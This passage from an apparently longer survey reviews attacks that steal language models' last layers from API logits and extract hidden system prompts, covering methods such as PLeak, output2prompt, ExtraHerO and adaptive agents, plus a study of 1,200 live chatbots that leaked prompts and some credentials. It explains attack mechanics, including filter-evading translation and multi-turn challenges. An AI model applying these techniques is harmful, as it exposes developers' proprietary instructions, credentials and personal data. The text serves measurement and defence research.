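With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, *W* has about 410 million entries, or some 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The unknown matrix *G* has 16.8 million entries. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how an attacker can narrow down *G*. Many models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, so these vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting that ellipsoid reduces *G* to an unknown rotation, which leaves about 8.4 million numbers unknown that no analysis of the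 logits can determine.

The 5% share would be smaller in a larger model. With a trillion parameters, a width of 16,384 and the same vocabulary, *W* would make up about 0.16% of the weights. A thief also cannot run the last layer without the others. The width is probably more useful to a competitor, since it tends to increase with the total number of parameters, which many developers keep secret.

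### The 2024 tests on OpenAI's models

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose, to make the model use a word more or less often. These two features together were enough. Suppose a customer adds a bias *B* to token *i*, so that it appears in the top five along with the usual favourite, *R*. Turning logits into log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so that amount cancels in a comparison:

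zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where *y* stands for the log probabilities that the API returned. Each query can compare four tokens with the favourite. At that rate a full list of 100,000 logits takes 25,000 queries, and 4,096 lists take about 100 million. Finding only the width is much cheaper, because slightly more than 4,096 tokens from each list will do, which brings the total to around 4 million queries.

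Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the last layer of two models and estimated what it would cost to recover the last layer of the other three.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
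| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, which is unusually strong evidence because outsiders normally can't check such a result. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, but in the same month Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had discovered the same weakness independently and put the cost at under $1,000. They also saw a use for it that providers might welcome. The set of logits that a model can produce works as a signature, so customers can check which model an API is running and whether the provider has changed it without telling them.

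OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this. A provider could stop customers from using biases and log probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It could replace the bias with a list of banned tokens, which prevents the attack but is less useful to customers. It could also add fake dimensions to the last layer, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. If a provider hides the log probabilities but keeps the bias, an attacker can still search for the smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice. The best version of this search took fewer than four queries per logit.

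### Later work on scores and rounding

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers were phasing out the bias feature by June 2025, but that it was still available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that customers could still see scores for the top 20 tokens from Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models.

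In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues show how to infer the numerical format of a model's logits from 20 log probabilities returned by a single query. Each log probability is a logit minus the same unknown number, so they search for a number that, when added back, turns all 20 into values that a particular storage format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A rival could learn something about OpenAI's engineering this way, but would not obtain any weights.

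*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that recovers more information with less access. The attacker can set biases on the logits but sees only which token the model picks. In exact arithmetic, this attacker could learn the differences between logits but not their actual values, since adding the same amount to every logit never changes which token is picked. But computers round, and in the common formats the gap between the numbers they can store doubles at every power of two. For example, a bias of 2 raises a logit of 30 to 32, where the gap becomes wider, but raises a logit of 29.875 only to 31.875, just below that point. A carefully chosen pair of biases can therefore make the model pick different tokens in two cases where the original logits differed by exactly the same amount.

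With a few assumptions about the arithmetic, Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries. They also extracted the whole last layer of a small model, a 512-by-64 matrix, from token choices alone, again up to an unknown change of the hidden vectors. Their fix subtracts the largest score from all the others before adding the bias. In their tests, this stopped the leak caused by rounding without changing the model's choices, but customers can still work out the differences between logits, which are enough to estimate the model's width.

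As another possible defence, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes adding noise to the logits to hide the width without making the answers noticeably worse. The noise may need careful design, because in Khilar's simulation of a model with a width of 64, random noise about as large as the logits still left the width recoverable. The error in the recovered matrix did grow in proportion to the noise, so random noise seems to protect the last layer better than the width.

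Researchers have not extended the attack to the second-to-last layer. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so, and in 2026 Khilar did not recover that layer's weights even in a small simulation.

### How hidden prompts affect token probabilities

Because the model computes every token partly from the system prompt, the prompt can affect even the probabilities behind answers on unrelated subjects. For an attacker choosing between two possible prompts, *s₁* and *s₂*, Bayes' rule gives the effect of seeing one answer *y* to a question *u*:

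P(s₁ | y, u) / P(s₂ | y, u) = [P(s₁) / P(s₂)] × [P(y | s₁ + u) / P(y | s₂ + u)]

Suppose prompt *s₁* sets the refund assistant's limit at $200 and prompt *s₂* sets it at $120. A customer asks for $150 back, and the assistant approves. If the assistant approves such a request 95% of the time under *s₁* and 5% under *s₂*, this one answer multiplies the odds in favour of *s₁* by 19. A question about opening hours would hardly change the odds, since both prompts lead to nearly the same reply. The probabilities the model assigns to the words of the reply would still differ very slightly, so an attacker who can see them learns more from each question than one who sees only the words.

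Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, measured how long a small change in a text continues to affect a model's predictions. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's predictions for later tokens. Even long after the replaced word, the complete list of probabilities still differed, mostly among tokens the model was very unlikely to choose, while the probabilities of the most likely tokens were almost the same as before.

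They then trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these traces, using many examples that paired a prompt with the next-token probabilities it had produced. This method, called inversion, doesn't require asking the model to repeat anything. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights, and 23% from the version trained for chat. The prompts were at most 64 tokens long, whereas some commercial system prompts run to about 4,000.

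Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the geometry of the last layer. Since the probabilities depend on only *h* hidden numbers, an attacker needs slightly more than *h* probabilities to capture all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. This makes it practical to record the probabilities over many steps of an answer, which helps because some parts of a prompt have little effect on the probabilities until the model uses them. The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The researchers included the text-only method, an earlier one, for comparison.

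| Hidden prompts | One step of probabilities (Morris and colleagues) | 64 steps of probabilities (Nazir and colleagues) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed instructions, similar to the training examples | 23% | 51% | 21% |
| Requests for computer code | 8% | 60% | 17% |
| Conversations about helpful and harmful requests | 7% | 13% | 1% |

These are all the kind of prompts that users write. System prompts were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues report token F1, which measures how many tokens the recovered and original texts share, with 100% for a perfect match. It was 38% and 34% on two collections of system prompts, and rose to 51% and 44% after extra training on 50 examples from each. A recovered prompt can score high and still contain a serious mistake. If "approve refunds under $200 without asking" is recovered as "approve refunds under $100 without asking", five of the six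 words match, so a word-level score would be 83%. A rival could still use that line, but it would give a fraudster the wrong limit.

The results also depend on training the inverter against the right model. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on a Llama 2 model to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, its token F1 on the mixed instructions was 38%, compared with 61% for the text-only method. Training a new inverter the same way against GPT-3.5 Turbo would require roughly 147 billion values (about 4,600 for each of 16 steps on two million prompts), which would be far too expensive to collect through an API. The researchers could collect that much data because they ran the target models themselves. A shop that rents a model with downloadable weights is more exposed, since an attacker can train the inverter on a private copy and use the shop's API only for the final step,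 provided the API returns probabilities.

Most chat windows show only text, but an attacker can make up for some of the missing detail by asking more questions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses this in its method, which assumes that the attacker has one answer to work from when the target is another user's message, but many when the target is a system prompt, because the same system prompt precedes every question the attacker asks.

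An attacker may also need only a few facts about the hidden text, such as whether a support assistant has a refund limit. *What do your logits know?* trained simple classifiers on the top 20 scores and found that these could predict attributes of the model's input better than chance, in some cases after only 100 examples.

### Different weights and prompts that behave alike

In the small network at the start of this section, no experiment could separate the 3 from the 2 and the 5. Larger networks have many such ambiguities. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that reordering the units in a layer, or doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving those coming out, does not change any answer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover the parameters of a simple model with one attention head, a component that decides which earlier tokens matter.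 According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed grows with the square of the size of the input vectors. With several heads, as in real language models, different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs, so in general the answers do not determine the parameters.

Khilar gives an extreme example from a simulated layer just below the last one. That layer's first matrix had 2,048 weights, and changing them along any of 1,792 directions had no effect on any output, because the inputs never used that part of the matrix. Networks with 32 and 34 hidden units also gave identical answers. Khilar concludes that this ambiguity is why the last-layer attack stops where it does. The ambiguity explains why nobody can recover the original weights, but a thief needs only a set that works equally well, and the ambiguity doesn't show that such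 a set is hard to find. The simulation also restricted the inputs to 8 of 64 dimensions, so much less may be undetermined in a real model.

Different prompts can also produce the same answers. If the refund assistant's instructions said "never approve $200 or more on your own" instead of "you may approve anything under $200", its decisions might be the same. The rule about three refunds in a day has no visible effect on the answers to a customer who makes only one claim, though it may shift their probabilities slightly. When two prompts make an answer equally likely, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so collecting more such answers never helps distinguish the prompts.

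This ambiguity hardly matters to a fraudster, but it is a problem for a company trying to prove that a rival copied its prompt. Two assistants could behave alike because they share a prompt, because two companies independently chose similar rules, or because one company tested the other's product and wrote its own instructions to match. To tell which happened, the company would need other evidence, such as an unusual phrase that appears in both prompts or a record of how the rival wrote its prompt.

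## Laboratory experiments on extracting known system prompts

Outsiders can rarely check whether a prompt extracted from a commercial product is genuine, so researchers test extraction attacks on models whose system prompts they set themselves. They attack the model as an outsider would and compare the result with the original prompt, which lets them measure how often the attack succeeds under those conditions.

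Those conditions are often easier than the ones a real attacker faces. Many planted prompts are only a few sentences long, and some are user requests standing in for system prompts. Researchers often run small models on their own machines, where nobody limits the number of questions or closes accounts for asking strange ones. They may also leave out the filters a commercial product has. A laboratory success rate is therefore useful for comparing attacks under the same conditions, but it predicts poorly how often an attack will succeed against any particular product.

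### Five kinds of attack

The simplest attack is to ask for the prompt. In *RepeatLeakage*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model asked to repeat its prompt will copy the real text rather than invent text. They added noise to a model's internal representation of one noun in a sentence. In one test with Llama 3, the noise reduced the probability of completing a factual sentence correctly from 92% to 40%, but reduced the probability of starting to repeat the sentence correctly only from 75% to 69%. This is weak support for their argument because they measured only the first token of the repetition and never added noise to that token, so the model could have scored well and still garbled the noun.

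An attacker can also ask for the prompt in a changed form, such as a translation or a version with the words in reverse order, and then undo the change. A filter that searches answers for sentences from the prompt won't find them.

Some attackers spread the request over several turns, either collecting the prompt in harmless-looking pieces or asking again after a refusal. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024), the average success rate rose from 17.7% in the first turn to 86.2% in the second, when the attacker challenged the model's first answer and repeated the request. The challenge alone, with no request for the prompt in either turn, succeeded only about 20% of the time.

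Software can also search for wording that extracts a system prompt, testing candidates on a model the attacker controls. The resulting wording may look like nonsense. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a related system, LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the attacks.

Finally, an attacker can reconstruct the prompt from the model's answers to ordinary questions. This resembles inversion from token probabilities but requires only the text of the answers. The model has no suspicious request to refuse, because any customer might ask the same questions.

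### Scoring a recovered prompt

Suppose the refund assistant's whole prompt is "Approve refunds under $200 without asking. Send larger claims to an employee." The table scores three attempts to recover it. Exact match requires the two texts to be identical. Word overlap is the share of the prompt's twelve words that appear in the recovered text in the same order. To measure similarity of meaning, researchers use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The similarity scores in the table are rough judgements because the result depends on the embedding model. For the last column, a tester gives each recovered text to an assistant as its prompt and compares its decisions on claims of $50, $150, $250 and $350 with those made under the original prompt.

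| Recovered text | Exact match | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My instructions are: Approve refunds under $200 without asking. Send larger claims to an employee." | No | 100% | Very high | 4 of 4 |
| "Pay back customers yourself when the amount is below $200; otherwise involve staff." | No | 8% | High | 4 of 4 |
| "Approve refunds under $100 without asking. Send larger claims to an employee." | No | 92% | Very high | 3 of 4 |

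Papers define "exact match" differently. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) counts a match whenever the recovered text contains every sentence of the prompt, even if it also contains other text. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) requires the two texts to be identical apart from punctuation. When Hui and colleagues ran the earlier paper's handwritten requests against Llama 2 with a set of role prompts, 48% of the prompts appeared in full somewhere in the answers, but only 0.4% were exact matches by *PLeak*'s definition.

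Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also count an extraction as an approximate match when word overlap reaches 90%. By that rule, the version with the wrong refund limit is a success and the accurate paraphrase is a failure.

Li and colleagues give an even more extreme example in their study of complex prompts. Their target instruction tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of these actions scored 59 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. A correct version, reworded and laid out with tags, scored 2.5. The reversed instruction also scored higher, 97 to 87, on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare words by meaning.

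### Handwritten and optimised requests

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito carried out the first systematic study. They gave system prompts from three collections to 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They wrote five extraction requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. To save money, they used only the best 15 against GPT-4, but they estimated that the full attack would cost less than a dollar per prompt.

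An attacker who receives 105 different answers has to choose one. The researchers trained a small model to estimate how much of the prompt each answer contained, partly from how well it agreed with the others, since a target model that invents a prompt is unlikely to invent the same one repeatedly. When this estimate was at least 90%, the chosen text was usually correct, and on five of the six models plotted in the main paper it was correct more than 90% of the time.

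The attack approximately recovered 68% to 95% of the prompts, depending on the model, and recovered every sentence in 43% to 74% of them. For GPT-4, the figures were 86% and 63%. GPT-4 and Llama 2 mark the boundary between system prompt and user message, but this did not prevent extraction. More capable models leaked slightly more, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Only one of the three collections of test prompts, with 153 role descriptions, resembled system prompts. The other two consisted of ordinary instructions and users' opening messages to ChatGPT, which models may be less likely to withhold than a company's rules.

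PLeak replaced handwriting with optimisation. The attacker collects a few prompts similar to the ones they hope to steal, called shadow prompts, and places them before a model they control. Software then searches for a query *q* that makes this model reproduce the shadow prompts, by minimising

L(q) = −Σ (1/nₛ) log P(s | s + q)

Here *s* is a shadow prompt, *nₛ* is its length in tokens, and the sum runs over all the shadow prompts. For a two-token prompt, a query's loss is 0.46 if the correct tokens get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.11 if both get 0.9. Optimising for the whole prompt at once is hard, so the software starts with the first few tokens and gradually lengthens the target. The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real system and keeps the longest text on which two answers agree.

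Hui and colleagues tested five models, each with about six or seven billion parameters, on five sets of prompts, using 16 shadow prompts from each set. PLeak recovered 82% of the prompts exactly on average, ranging from 33% to nearly 100% across combinations of model and prompt set. The handwritten requests mostly scored close to zero. This comparison overstates PLeak's advantage because some of the models, such as GPT-J and OPT, were built to continue text and had little training in following requests. Vicuna is a fairer test because its developers had trained it on conversations. On Vicuna, PLeak recovered 66% to 79% of each set, while the better of two collections of handwritten requests recovered 21% to 53%.

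The attacker in these tests also optimised the queries on the same kind of model as the target. The prompts averaged between 23 and 190 tokens, depending on the set, much shorter than many commercial prompts. PLeak did transfer to live applications on the Poe platform whose underlying models the researchers didn't know.

### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small model, output2prompt, to reconstruct prompts from a language model's answers. For system prompts, they asked four harmless questions, such as what the assistant could do for the user, and collected 64 short replies for each system prompt. They had GPT-3.5 write 26,000 system prompts from the names and descriptions of real chatbots, and used 25,000 for training and the rest for testing.

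On the test prompts, the average cosine similarity between recovered and original text was 98%, although BLEU was only 37. GPT-4o, which read the prompts but did not run them, judged 99% of the pairs likely to produce similar outputs. These prompts were unusually easy to recover because one model had written them all to the same specification and also generated the answers. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, cosine similarity fell to 90% and BLEU to 6, and GPT-4o judged 66% of the pairs likely to produce similar outputs.

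The method also cannot recover a rule that never affects the answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a history assistant that acts as a futurist when the user types a secret keyword. Without the keyword, the reconstructed prompt would describe only the history assistant.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PRSA*, tried to reproduce what a prompt does from as little as one example of its input and output. Sellers of prompts often display such examples to attract customers. A language model guesses the prompt, guided by notes on features that earlier guesses for similar prompts had missed, such as tone or sentence structure. The software then removes words specific to the example, so that a prompt copied from an advertisement for running shoes should also be able to advertise umbrellas.

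*PRSA* scores a copied prompt by measuring how similar its outputs are to the original's, then dividing by how similar the original's outputs are to one another, since models rarely answer twice in the same words. In a test on prompts for GPT-3.5, simple guessing scored 0.40 and PRSA scored 0.75. Without the step that removes example-specific words, PRSA scored 0.48. The final version of the paper, published in 2025, reports that prompts leak more when their outputs carry more information about them, as one would expect when prompts are inferred from outputs.

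Results on research prompts may not carry over to the prompts people actually write. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) found that real users' prompts differed from academic ones in length, meaning and subject, and that existing reconstruction attacks performed poorly on them. To address this, it proposed repeatedly revising the guessed prompt based on how its outputs differed from the original's.

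### Newer models and adaptive attacks

Direct requests still worked well in 2025. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) introduced a framework called SPE-LLM and used it to test three kinds of direct request on five models. The first gave the model step-by-step instructions, the second showed examples of the desired answer, and the third placed the request between harmless questions. They counted an attempt as successful if the cosine similarity between the answer and the system prompt was at least 0.9. The table shows the result of the most successful method for each model when the system prompt had no protection.

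| Model | Short prompts in several languages | Longer synthetic prompts | Short role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| Falcon 3 (7 billion) | 95% | 76% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 88% | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 80% | 41% |

GPT-4.1 was harder to attack than GPT-4, especially with role prompts. This differs from the 2023 pattern, in which stronger models leaked slightly more. Length also had no consistent effect.

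Das and colleagues also report a higher rate of exact matches than PLeak, 87% against 73% on Llama and 72% against 60% on Falcon. However, they took PLeak's figures from the original paper, which tested Llama 2 and the first Falcon, while they ran their own attack on Llama 3 and Falcon 3. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

More recent attackers adapt to each target. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave an AI agent 28 strategies, half of them for a single message and half for longer conversations. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest value of

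r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where *r* is the strategy's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts with all strategies. After ten attempts, a strategy that has worked in six of eight tries scores 1.51, while one that has worked in one of two tries scores 2.02. The agent picks the second, because it still knows little about it.

Researchers planted a 1,168-token prompt in four models and allowed each attack three attempts. Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests, reached a cosine similarity of 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 but only 0.70 on GPT-4o, while PLeak scored 0.77 and 0.45. The adaptive agent scored 0.75 and 0.73, much worse than Raccoon on DeepSeek V3 and barely better on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, the adaptive agent improved with more attempts. An agent with no strategies beat it after three attempts (0.80 to 0.76) but fell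 behind after ten (0.80 to 0.89).

Zheng and colleagues also tested four newer models with known, unprotected prompts. The recovered text had an average similarity to the real prompt of 0.60 on Claude Opus 4.5, 0.70 on Gemini 3 Pro, 0.78 on GPT-5.2 and 0.79 on Grok 4.1 Fast. None of these averages reached the 0.9 that Das and colleagues required to count an extraction as successful, though different embedding models can give quite different scores to the same pair of texts.

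### Longer prompts and agents

Li and colleagues examined complexity more directly, using 150 prompts at five levels. The first three levels range from a bare role to prompts of about 500 tokens with output formats, tools and multi-step logic. The fourth adds reminders and decoy text meant to resist extraction, and the fifth consists of the long commercial prompts the researchers had collected. Some of these may be inaccurate copies, but this doesn't affect the scoring, because the researchers set the system prompts themselves and so knew the exact text to be extracted.

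A basic attack on GPT-4o recovered less at each higher level. It also did worse when software passed on only the model's final answer, without its reasoning and tool calls, as many commercial systems do. Length, structure and resistance to extraction rose together across the levels, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the prompts harder to steal.

The researchers built an attack called ExtraHerO for complex prompts. It begins with a generic outline of an agent's prompt, with places for the role, workflow, tools, output format and constraints. After a first attempt at the whole prompt, it works on one part at a time. One language model writes a question, the target answers, and a second model updates the draft and notes what still seems to be missing. The next question targets that gap. Later questions use the draft of the whole prompt as context, so they look like a natural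 continuation of the conversation.

To decide when to stop, ExtraHerO calculates the number of new distinct tokens in the draft after each round as a share of the previous total. If a draft with 200 distinct tokens gains 10, the gain is 5%, below the 15% threshold that worked best. The attack ends when gains stay low and the notes on what is missing stop changing. If the notes stay the same but many new words keep appearing, the new text is probably fabricated, and the attack restarts with a different approach.

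The researchers compared ExtraHerO with five older attacks. They used BLEU, the similarity of whole passages, and a new measure called structural keyword matching. For the last, a language model lists the important terms in the original prompt, such as tool names and constraints, and the score is the share of those terms that appear in the recovered text.

| Attack on GPT-4o | BLEU | Similarity of meaning | Structural keywords recovered |
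|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.3 | 50% | 17% |
| Asking the model to continue from the prompt's opening words | 11.3 | 61% | 20% |
| output2prompt | 0.2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| PRSA | 0.7 | 63% | 5% |
| Repeated revision of a guessed prompt (T-GPS) | 1.2 | 59% | 10% |
| ExtraHerO | 5.0 | 75% | 31% |

The older attacks did badly, partly because the original output2prompt model could write at most 256 tokens and so could not reproduce a prompt of 4,000. The comparison left out PLeak and the large sets of handwritten requests, and Raccoon's result on DeepSeek V3 suggests that a good fixed request can still recover a fairly long prompt from some models. The direct request's similarity score had a standard deviation of 34 points, which suggests that it often failed completely and sometimes recovered nearly everything.

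ExtraHerO ranks first on the measures its developers prefer and third on BLEU. They have good reasons to distrust BLEU, but their own measure also has gaps. It would not detect the refusals inserted in the calendar example, because "calendar" and "meetings" appear in both versions, and it doesn't penalise invented material. In one test, ExtraHerO recovered an inventory assistant's three tools and its rule about stock falling below ten units, and scored 100%. The recovered text also listed responsibilities for supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which were not in the original.

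A better reconstruction also made little difference to how a copied chatbot behaved. ExtraHerO's average advantage in functional similarity was 2.3%. However, the test used ten general questions, such as what the assistant's role was. The answers would seldom depend on a detailed rule, so a copied refund assistant with the wrong refund limit could pass.

Most of the improvement came from repeated questioning. In a separate test of the components, the direct request recovered 1% of the keywords, the question-and-revision loop alone recovered 17%, and the full system recovered 21%. The loop's score fell to 14% when it worked part by part without the stopping and restarting rules.

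The differences were larger on six agents that operate phones, web browsers or desktop computers by looking at the screen. These agents mostly click and type, so the attackers displayed their questions on a web page and read what the agent typed into a text box. If the agent refused or stopped, they restarted the session, which the operator of a live service might notice. ExtraHerO recovered 77% of the keywords from MobileAgent's prompt, between 17% and 35% from four others, and 4% from SeeAct's, whose tool descriptions are very long. Each figure describes a single prompt. The older attacks recovered no keywords in most cases.

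The extractions looked much more successful when scored by similarity of meaning than by keywords recovered. ExtraHerO's text for SeeAct scored 78% on similarity despite missing nearly all the keywords. Direct requests recovered no keywords from any of the six agents but still scored between 53% and 63%.

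## Measurements of prompt leakage in live systems

Researchers studying live systems usually don't have the original prompt to compare with the text they extract. The extracted text may be the real prompt, a loose description of it, or something the model made up in response to the request.

### Checking an extracted prompt

Confirmation from the developer is the best evidence that an extracted prompt is genuine, and a published or accidentally exposed copy is nearly as good. Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 Poe applications whose prompts were public, so they could score each attempt exactly. However, developers who publish their prompts have little reason to protect them, and their applications may leak more readily than others.

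Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito attacked four commercial chatbots (Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude). They asked for answers in languages such as Japanese and French, which an English-only filter might miss, and then translated the answers back. Agreement between languages gave them some confidence in the result. For Claude 3, they could also compare the result with a public version of the prompt from 4 March 2024. The text they recovered gave the current date as 13 March 2024. This is useful evidence because a model whose knowledge ends in August 2023 could hardly get the correct date except from text in its input.

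Other researchers compare leaked prompts with one another. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) counted 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors in four public collections. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took prompts for 88 products from six collections and asked the collections' maintainers how they check new entries. The maintainers said they repeat each extraction in separate chats and see whether the text fits the product. Fifty of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection. The two versions overlapped by more than 70% in 22 cases and were nearly identical in eight.

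Low overlap between two copies of a prompt doesn't prove that either is fake. One collection's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the second included full tool descriptions. Lin and colleagues calculated overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60%. High overlap can also be misleading, because collectors may copy from each other.

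The software developer Simon Willison made a similar comparison with what appeared to be a hidden prompt from GPT-5. He couldn't confirm the text himself, but he suspected it was accurate after finding that the odd phrase "desired oververbosity" had also appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. A model is unlikely to invent that phrase by chance, but it might repeat it if its training data included the earlier leaks, which are on public websites.

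The collections show that many products have leaked their system prompts, but they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate because they leave out products whose prompts people tried and failed to extract.

### How a model can invent the same prompt repeatedly

Researchers who don't have the real system prompt for comparison usually repeat the attack. If ten attempts produce ten conflicting prompts, at least nine are wrong. If the attempts agree, the text may be genuine, but the outputs all come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

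Suppose a shop's assistant has no system prompt. After a chat about a broken kettle, a customer asks for its instructions. The model writes the most likely instructions for a shop assistant, such as to be polite, discuss only the shop's products and pass complaints to staff. If it gives some version of this answer 90% of the time, the chance of seeing it in at least seven of ten attempts is about 99%. If it does so half the time, the chance is 17%. Repetition therefore measures how likely the model is to give an answer, whether that answer is in its input or is a good guess.

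Asking for the prompt in different ways is a better test of whether the model's answer is real, since an invented prompt may change with the wording of the request. The estimator that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained used this approach, but they tested it only in a laboratory experiment where every model had a hidden prompt.

Specific details are harder to guess and easier to check. If an extracted prompt contains a rule that refunds under $200 need no approval, two genuine claims, for $190 and $210, would show whether the assistant follows it.

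### The GPT Store test of 2024

*LeakAgent* (2024), originally called PrivAgent, trained a model to write extraction requests and tested the best ones on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. It reported success on all 12, compared with nine for handwritten requests and two for PLeak. In a separate test, Meta's PromptGuard filter blocked every handwritten request but none of the trained model's.

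The researchers didn't know the true prompts, so they asked researchers outside the project whether each extracted text was related to its application. A made-up prompt for a travel planner would also pass this test. On known prompts in the laboratory, the same method reached an average similarity of 0.75 with GPT-4o, and between 0.53 and 0.81 across six models. The method probably got a perfect score on live applications largely because being related to an application is an easier standard to meet than being similar to its true prompt.

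### The survey of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues published a much larger test in June 2026, with a stricter check. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms for building and sharing chatbots and agents: GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They selected popular applications across a variety of functions and categories, so the sample is broad but not random. Each platform counts equally, regardless of how many people use it.

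The researchers took extraction requests from public collections and sent each one to each application ten times. Where they could contact the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise they flagged a possible leak if at least seven of the ten answers to a request contained the suspected prompt with the same meaning. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the team counted a leak only if both agreed.

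By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% on one platform to 93.5% on another. The paper doesn't reveal which platform had which rate.

The paper also doesn't report how many leaks developers confirmed. The team contacted 368 developers. If each had confirmed one application, the evidence for about two-thirds of the leaks would still be repetition and the reviewers' judgement, and some of those prompts may have been invented. But an application that revealed its prompt in three of every ten attempts would almost always fail the seven-in-ten rule, although an attacker who asked ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing the prompt at least once. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 89%. It is unlikely to be small, because even if half of the counted leaks were invented, 44% of the applications would have leaked.

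About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had prompts that told the model not to disclose them. Such instructions failed in at least about 80% of the applications that had them. The exact rate is unknown because nobody saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. If all 136 had such an instruction, then 553 of 689 applications with one leaked. If some had none, the failure rate was higher.

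The next table shows what the leaked prompts contained. The paper gives percentages of the leaking applications, so the smaller counts are approximate. One application can appear in several rows.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic (task descriptions and operating rules) | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
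| Text from a private knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data, including some home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Credentials, such as API keys and private API addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

For the refund assistant, functional logic would include the $200 limit. Credentials were rare, but a thief could use them immediately, without building a product or planning a fraud. The defence rules came mostly from one platform and described how its model detects and refuses attacks, which could help someone design a request that gets around those rules.

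All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four assigned no severity, and OpenAI says in its public policy that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty programme because they aren't separate faults it can fix directly. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some deleted personal information or cancelled exposed credentials, including the mapping key in the travel-planning application. The platforms had not yet told the researchers of any fixes. The paper also tests defences and proposes a new one.

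### Just Ask

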